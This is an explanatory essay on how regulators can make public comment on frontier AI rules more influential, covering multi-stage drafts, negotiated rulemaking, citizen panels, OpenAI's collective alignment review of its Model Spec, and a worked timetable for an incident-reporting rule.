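People with little time can respond to a list of options, or to a draft, more easily than to an open question. But offering a list requires staff to develop designs they will not use. Writing a page on each option might take a couple of weeks, but estimating the costs of all of them could take months.

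The list of options is useful only if officials would accept more than one of them. Adding an option just to retreat from it later, as a minister suggested in the British disability benefits case, would not help.

Successive drafts let people respond to what officials did with the first comments, as happened with the EU code of practice. They work better with a published list of changes, because a small organisation may not have time to compare two long texts. The list should also include the major requests officials rejected, with their reasons. California's working group on frontier AI published something like this, but only in its final report, when commenters could no longer dispute it.

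Extra drafts also take time, up to 15 weeks each for the EU code, and this one case can't show whether three rounds led to more uptake than one would have.

### Reaching people who rarely comment

According to Rossi and Stack's *Representative Rulemaking* (2023), in many US rulemakings no individual or public interest group comments. They argue that the law invites everyone to comment but lets the balance of opinion depend on who does. Agencies have tried to correct this by holding workshops, inviting particular groups to comment, and appointing officials to speak for people such as taxpayers, but only irregularly and for a small share of rules.

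Rossi and Stack propose that each agency, when it starts work on a rule, name the groups it expects to hear from, and report in the final rule whether those groups took part. If a weaker group seemed unlikely to take part, the agency would hold a contest to choose an organisation to represent it. The invented aviation agency, for example, might name people who live under drone routes and choose a tenants' association to speak for them.

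Naming the groups would take very little time, while a contest would probably add several weeks. Both would make it harder for an agency to overlook who was missing, but the agency could still record that the tenants' association took part and then reject everything the association asked for.

Some legal scholars doubt that written comments suit individuals. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) uses three categories of argument from the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny. Managerial arguments rely on technical expertise, pluralist arguments weigh competing interests, and communitarian arguments draw on a community's history and experience, often through stories. Companies and national campaign groups are good at the first two, but individuals mostly use the third, which judges rarely require agencies to answer.

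A nurse who sleeps during the day could tell the aviation agency how drones overhead would affect her rest. Her comment would be relevant, but the agency could ignore it with little legal risk, whereas it would have to respond to an acoustic study. Better publicity and translation would help more people like her submit comments, but would not give those comments more legal weight.

Holm and Goodwin suggest giving individuals technical help, giving communities' experience a formal place in the process, and using methods other than written comment. Their evidence for the problem is stronger than their evidence for these remedies, because they analysed written comments and did not test whether officials respond more to the same people in another setting. Technical help seems the most likely of the three to get more comments used. An adviser could show the nurse how to log the time and loudness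 of each flight, which would give the agency data it could use.

In April 2023 President Biden ordered US agencies to design public participation to include underserved communities, and to consult affected people when planning rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Major rules often take years, so few could have gone through the whole process while the order was in force, and its effect on decisions would be very hard to measure.

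Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner (2026), in *Sidelining the Public*, treat the revocation as part of a longer decline. They conclude that agencies have stricter duties to involve the public than Congress does, and more practice at it, but that all three branches have added obstacles over the past 50 years. If they are right, moving the details of a frontier AI law from a statute to an agency's regulations could give the public more influence, even with an ordinary comment period.

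AI might eventually make outreach cheaper. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents discuss policy proposals on behalf of people, using transcripts of earlier interviews with them. The agents are instructed to press for specific changes early on and to change their minds when they hear a good argument. A regulator could use such agents to involve people who have half an hour for an interview but not a week to write a submission. The regulator would still have to decide what to do with the result, and the people interviewed would need a way to check that their agent had represented them properly.

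### Negotiating the draft

In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings together representatives of the main affected groups and tries to agree on a proposed rule with them. It then publishes the proposal for comment in the usual way. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014), a history of the procedure, traces it to a 1979 essay by the legal scholar Peter Schuck on the drawbacks of adversarial rulemaking. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 1990, and supporters promised that it would save time and prevent lawsuits.

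Agencies used negotiated rulemaking less than the enthusiasm for it suggested. They announced 67 between 1983 and the end of 1996, but abandoned 13 before any agreement could develop and had finished only 35.

Cary Coglianese tested the two promises of negotiated rulemaking and found little support for either. He concluded that it "has not proven itself superior to the informal rulemaking that agencies ordinarily use", as quoted in Government Executive's *Study* (1998). *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) reported that opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall.

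Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. Agencies may also have chosen to negotiate rules that were already likely to end in court, although they had reason to avoid disputes that looked hopeless. But the results seriously weaken the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of negotiated rulemaking, disputed the findings, and Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that its promises "remain unfulfilled".

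Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who gets a seat on the committee or what the committee agreed. In 1996, companies that service student loans told a federal appeals court that an Education Department official had promised to follow whatever the negotiators agreed on. The court refused to enforce that promise, partly because doing so would have made the later public comment period pointless.

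Participants did not clearly prefer negotiated rulemaking. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed people who had taken part in EPA rulemakings. Of those in negotiated rulemakings, 85% said the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of those in ordinary ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

None of these studies measured uptake. The negotiators very probably gain influence, since they help write the text. Everyone else may lose some, because an agency that has just reached a delicate agreement has a strong reason not to reopen it for a commenter who was not there. This would be a particular risk with frontier AI rules, because a regulator could include every major developer in the negotiations but would have to pick a handful of people to speak for everyone the developers' models might affect.

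### Reopening a rule on a fixed date

An agency can also commit to taking comments again after a rule has been in force for a set time, when commenters can draw on experience with it. A year after a reporting rule took effect, for example, companies would know what a report cost to prepare, and the regulator would know how many reports were useful.

GAO's studies of interim final rules showed that agencies can easily forget a promise to revisit a rule if it has no date. In the earlier study, agencies changed most of the rules they revisited, but they had chosen which ones to revisit, so a fixed schedule would probably lead to fewer changes per review.

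US law already requires agencies to review certain rules that affect many small businesses, but the ten-year deadline would be far too long for frontier AI.

A sunset clause is a stronger form of fixed review, under which the rule expires unless the agency renews it, so officials who ignore the comments lose the rule. But a new administration could also end the rule by doing nothing, as happened to the proposed federal reporting requirement for AI developers. A fixed review without automatic expiry avoids that risk but gives commenters less power.

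Each review also takes time, since officials who want to amend a rule usually have to repeat the whole procedure. Companies may delay spending on compliance when they know the rule could change in a year.

### Citizen panels and the promise to answer

A representative citizen panel addresses the problem of who takes part. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts and interest groups, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Some sponsors promise beforehand to respond to each recommendation.

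In 2019 France's President Macron made one of the strongest promises to act on public input, saying that proposals from a climate panel of 150 citizens would go "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or direct regulation. The panel worked for about nine months and made 149 proposals, and Macron accepted all but three. Ministers and legislators later weakened many of them. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. The members were not neutral, because the proposals were their own, but the score shows that a government can publicly accept proposals and still fall far short of enacting them.

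The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected nearly 300 examples of such panels for a 2020 report, but had data on implementation for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. This result can't be fairly compared with the much lower rate at which US agencies grant commenters' requests, because authorities that follow a panel's advice are more likely to keep and share records of it. A panel may also recommend things the authority already planned to do.

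*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) looked more closely at what happens to individual proposals. The project collected 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities (methods paper by Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith), which were in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The main analysis covered 571 of the proposals.

The researchers sorted the proposals into those that local authorities rejected, those they changed or carried out in part, and those they carried out in full. If officials accepted a proposal and then did nothing, it counted as a failure. This test is stricter than the one used in most studies of US rules, because those studies don't follow a rule after the agency publishes its final text.

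The content of a proposal had the most influence on whether authorities carried it out. They were less likely to do so if it was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if it had support within the municipality. The characteristics of the town had little effect. Font and colleagues conclude that councils cherry-pick proposals that are easy to carry out or close to what they already wanted.

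Authorities also carried out more proposals from better-run processes, which the researchers identified by their use of facilitators, good information and outside consultants. Councils that pay for these things may already be more willing to listen, so the procedures may not explain the whole difference.

Participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, did particularly well. The council has usually set money aside before it asks residents, and this early commitment favours the public. A regulator cannot hand over a budget for an AI rule, but it could promise in advance to include a panel's preferred option in the draft. That would probably give the panel more influence than a promise to reply, because its idea would get the same analysis and public scrutiny as the agency's own.

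The Spanish study is good evidence about which proposals succeed, but weaker evidence about panels on AI, because it included participatory budgets and strategic plans, in which people asked for things as simple as paving a road. A frontier AI rule would involve fewer cheap, popular requests.

### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI has also sought public input on its Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025 to help review it. Without reading the document, participants ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 hypothetical user requests and explained their choices.

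OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. This figure measures how well the existing rules, as interpreted by the model, matched participants' views. It does not measure whether their input changed the rules, because this level of agreement required no changes.

The disagreements were more useful. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company said it adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. Published accounts describe one example of each in detail.

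| Subject | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted a clarification that the permission applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Rejected, because of the risk of mass political targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had done more research and product work |

The wording of the adopted change comes from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes. The pattern resembles cherry-picking in Spain, because OpenAI accepted a change that fitted its existing policy and refused or postponed two riskier ones that many participants wanted. OpenAI also said openly that it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules.

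The refusals may still be right, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people could order personalised propaganda. But OpenAI never showed them its final proposals, so they could not say whether it had understood them or respond to its reasons. A second round showing participants the proposed wording and the company's objections would have been a simple improvement.

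OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can look for requests it overlooked. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January 2026, contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers, many of them written by participants. The researchers also produced a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each request, but warned that it often reflects the group's dominant views. Officials who rely on a summary of public comments face the same problem. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

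### One reporting rule, two timetables

In this example, which uses invented figures, an AI regulator has 120 days to write a rule on how frontier developers must report safety incidents. It could spend half that time on a finished draft and then take comments once, for 30 days. Or it could start with an options paper and add a reply period and a response document. The last column shows how good the evidence is that each step raises uptake.

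| Step | Single window | Several stages | Evidence that the step raises uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an options paper | None | Days 1–10 | Reasoning |
| Take comments on the options | None | Days 11–24 | Some measured support from the studies of advance notices, but no clear test of timing |
| Write the draft | Days 1–60 | Days 11–45 | Not a consultation step |
| Take comments on the draft | Days 61–90 | Days 46–75 | Measured: agencies grant some requests at this stage |
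| Take replies | None | Days 76–85 | Reasoning and officials' accounts |
| Revise the rule and answer comments | Days 91–120 | Days 76–120 | Reasoning: more time should make larger changes possible |
| Publish a response document with a list of changes | Brief reasons only | Day 120 | Reasoning: US agencies often answer comments without changing the text |

Suppose the regulator, like the aviation agency, has eight people who can each spend six hours per working day on the rule. Either plan brings in 200 comments on the draft. The options paper attracts another 80 and the reply period another 40. Each submission takes four hours to read, check and answer.

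| Staff hours | Single window | Several stages |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the options paper and draft | 2,064 | 1,216 |
| Handling submissions | 800 | 1,280 |
| Revising the draft after comments | 208 | 576 |

The multi-stage plan takes no more calendar time, but it gives staff about 40% less time to write. The regulator would publish a rougher draft and have nearly three times as many hours to improve it. This would be worthwhile if people outside the regulator know things its staff do not, which seems likely with incidents inside AI companies, but not if the regulator already had years of experience with similar reports.

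Suppose the staff initially favour one full report within 72 hours of an incident, but a group of security researchers prefers a short warning within 24 hours and a full report after 30 days. If there is only one comment period, the researchers cannot say so until day 61, when the draft already has forms, definitions and cost estimates for one report. Staff would then have 208 hours to redo all of that and make every other change.

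If the regulator publishes an options paper, the researchers can compare both designs on day 11, and if they persuade the regulator, it can write the draft around two reports. A developer might then object that no company can confirm an incident within 24 hours. During the reply period, a hospital that already sends early warnings about data breaches could explain that its first notice contains only what staff know at the time. The regulator could then keep the deadline and shorten the form.

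A US federal regulator subject to White House review could not follow either timetable, since the two reviews alone typically take longer than 120 days. Even without those reviews, the multi-stage plan has little slack. If the draft came out ten days late, the regulator could drop the reply period and still finish on time, with about 400 hours left for revisions. But it would not hear from the hospital, and might give up the 24-hour warning because of an objection that someone could have answered.
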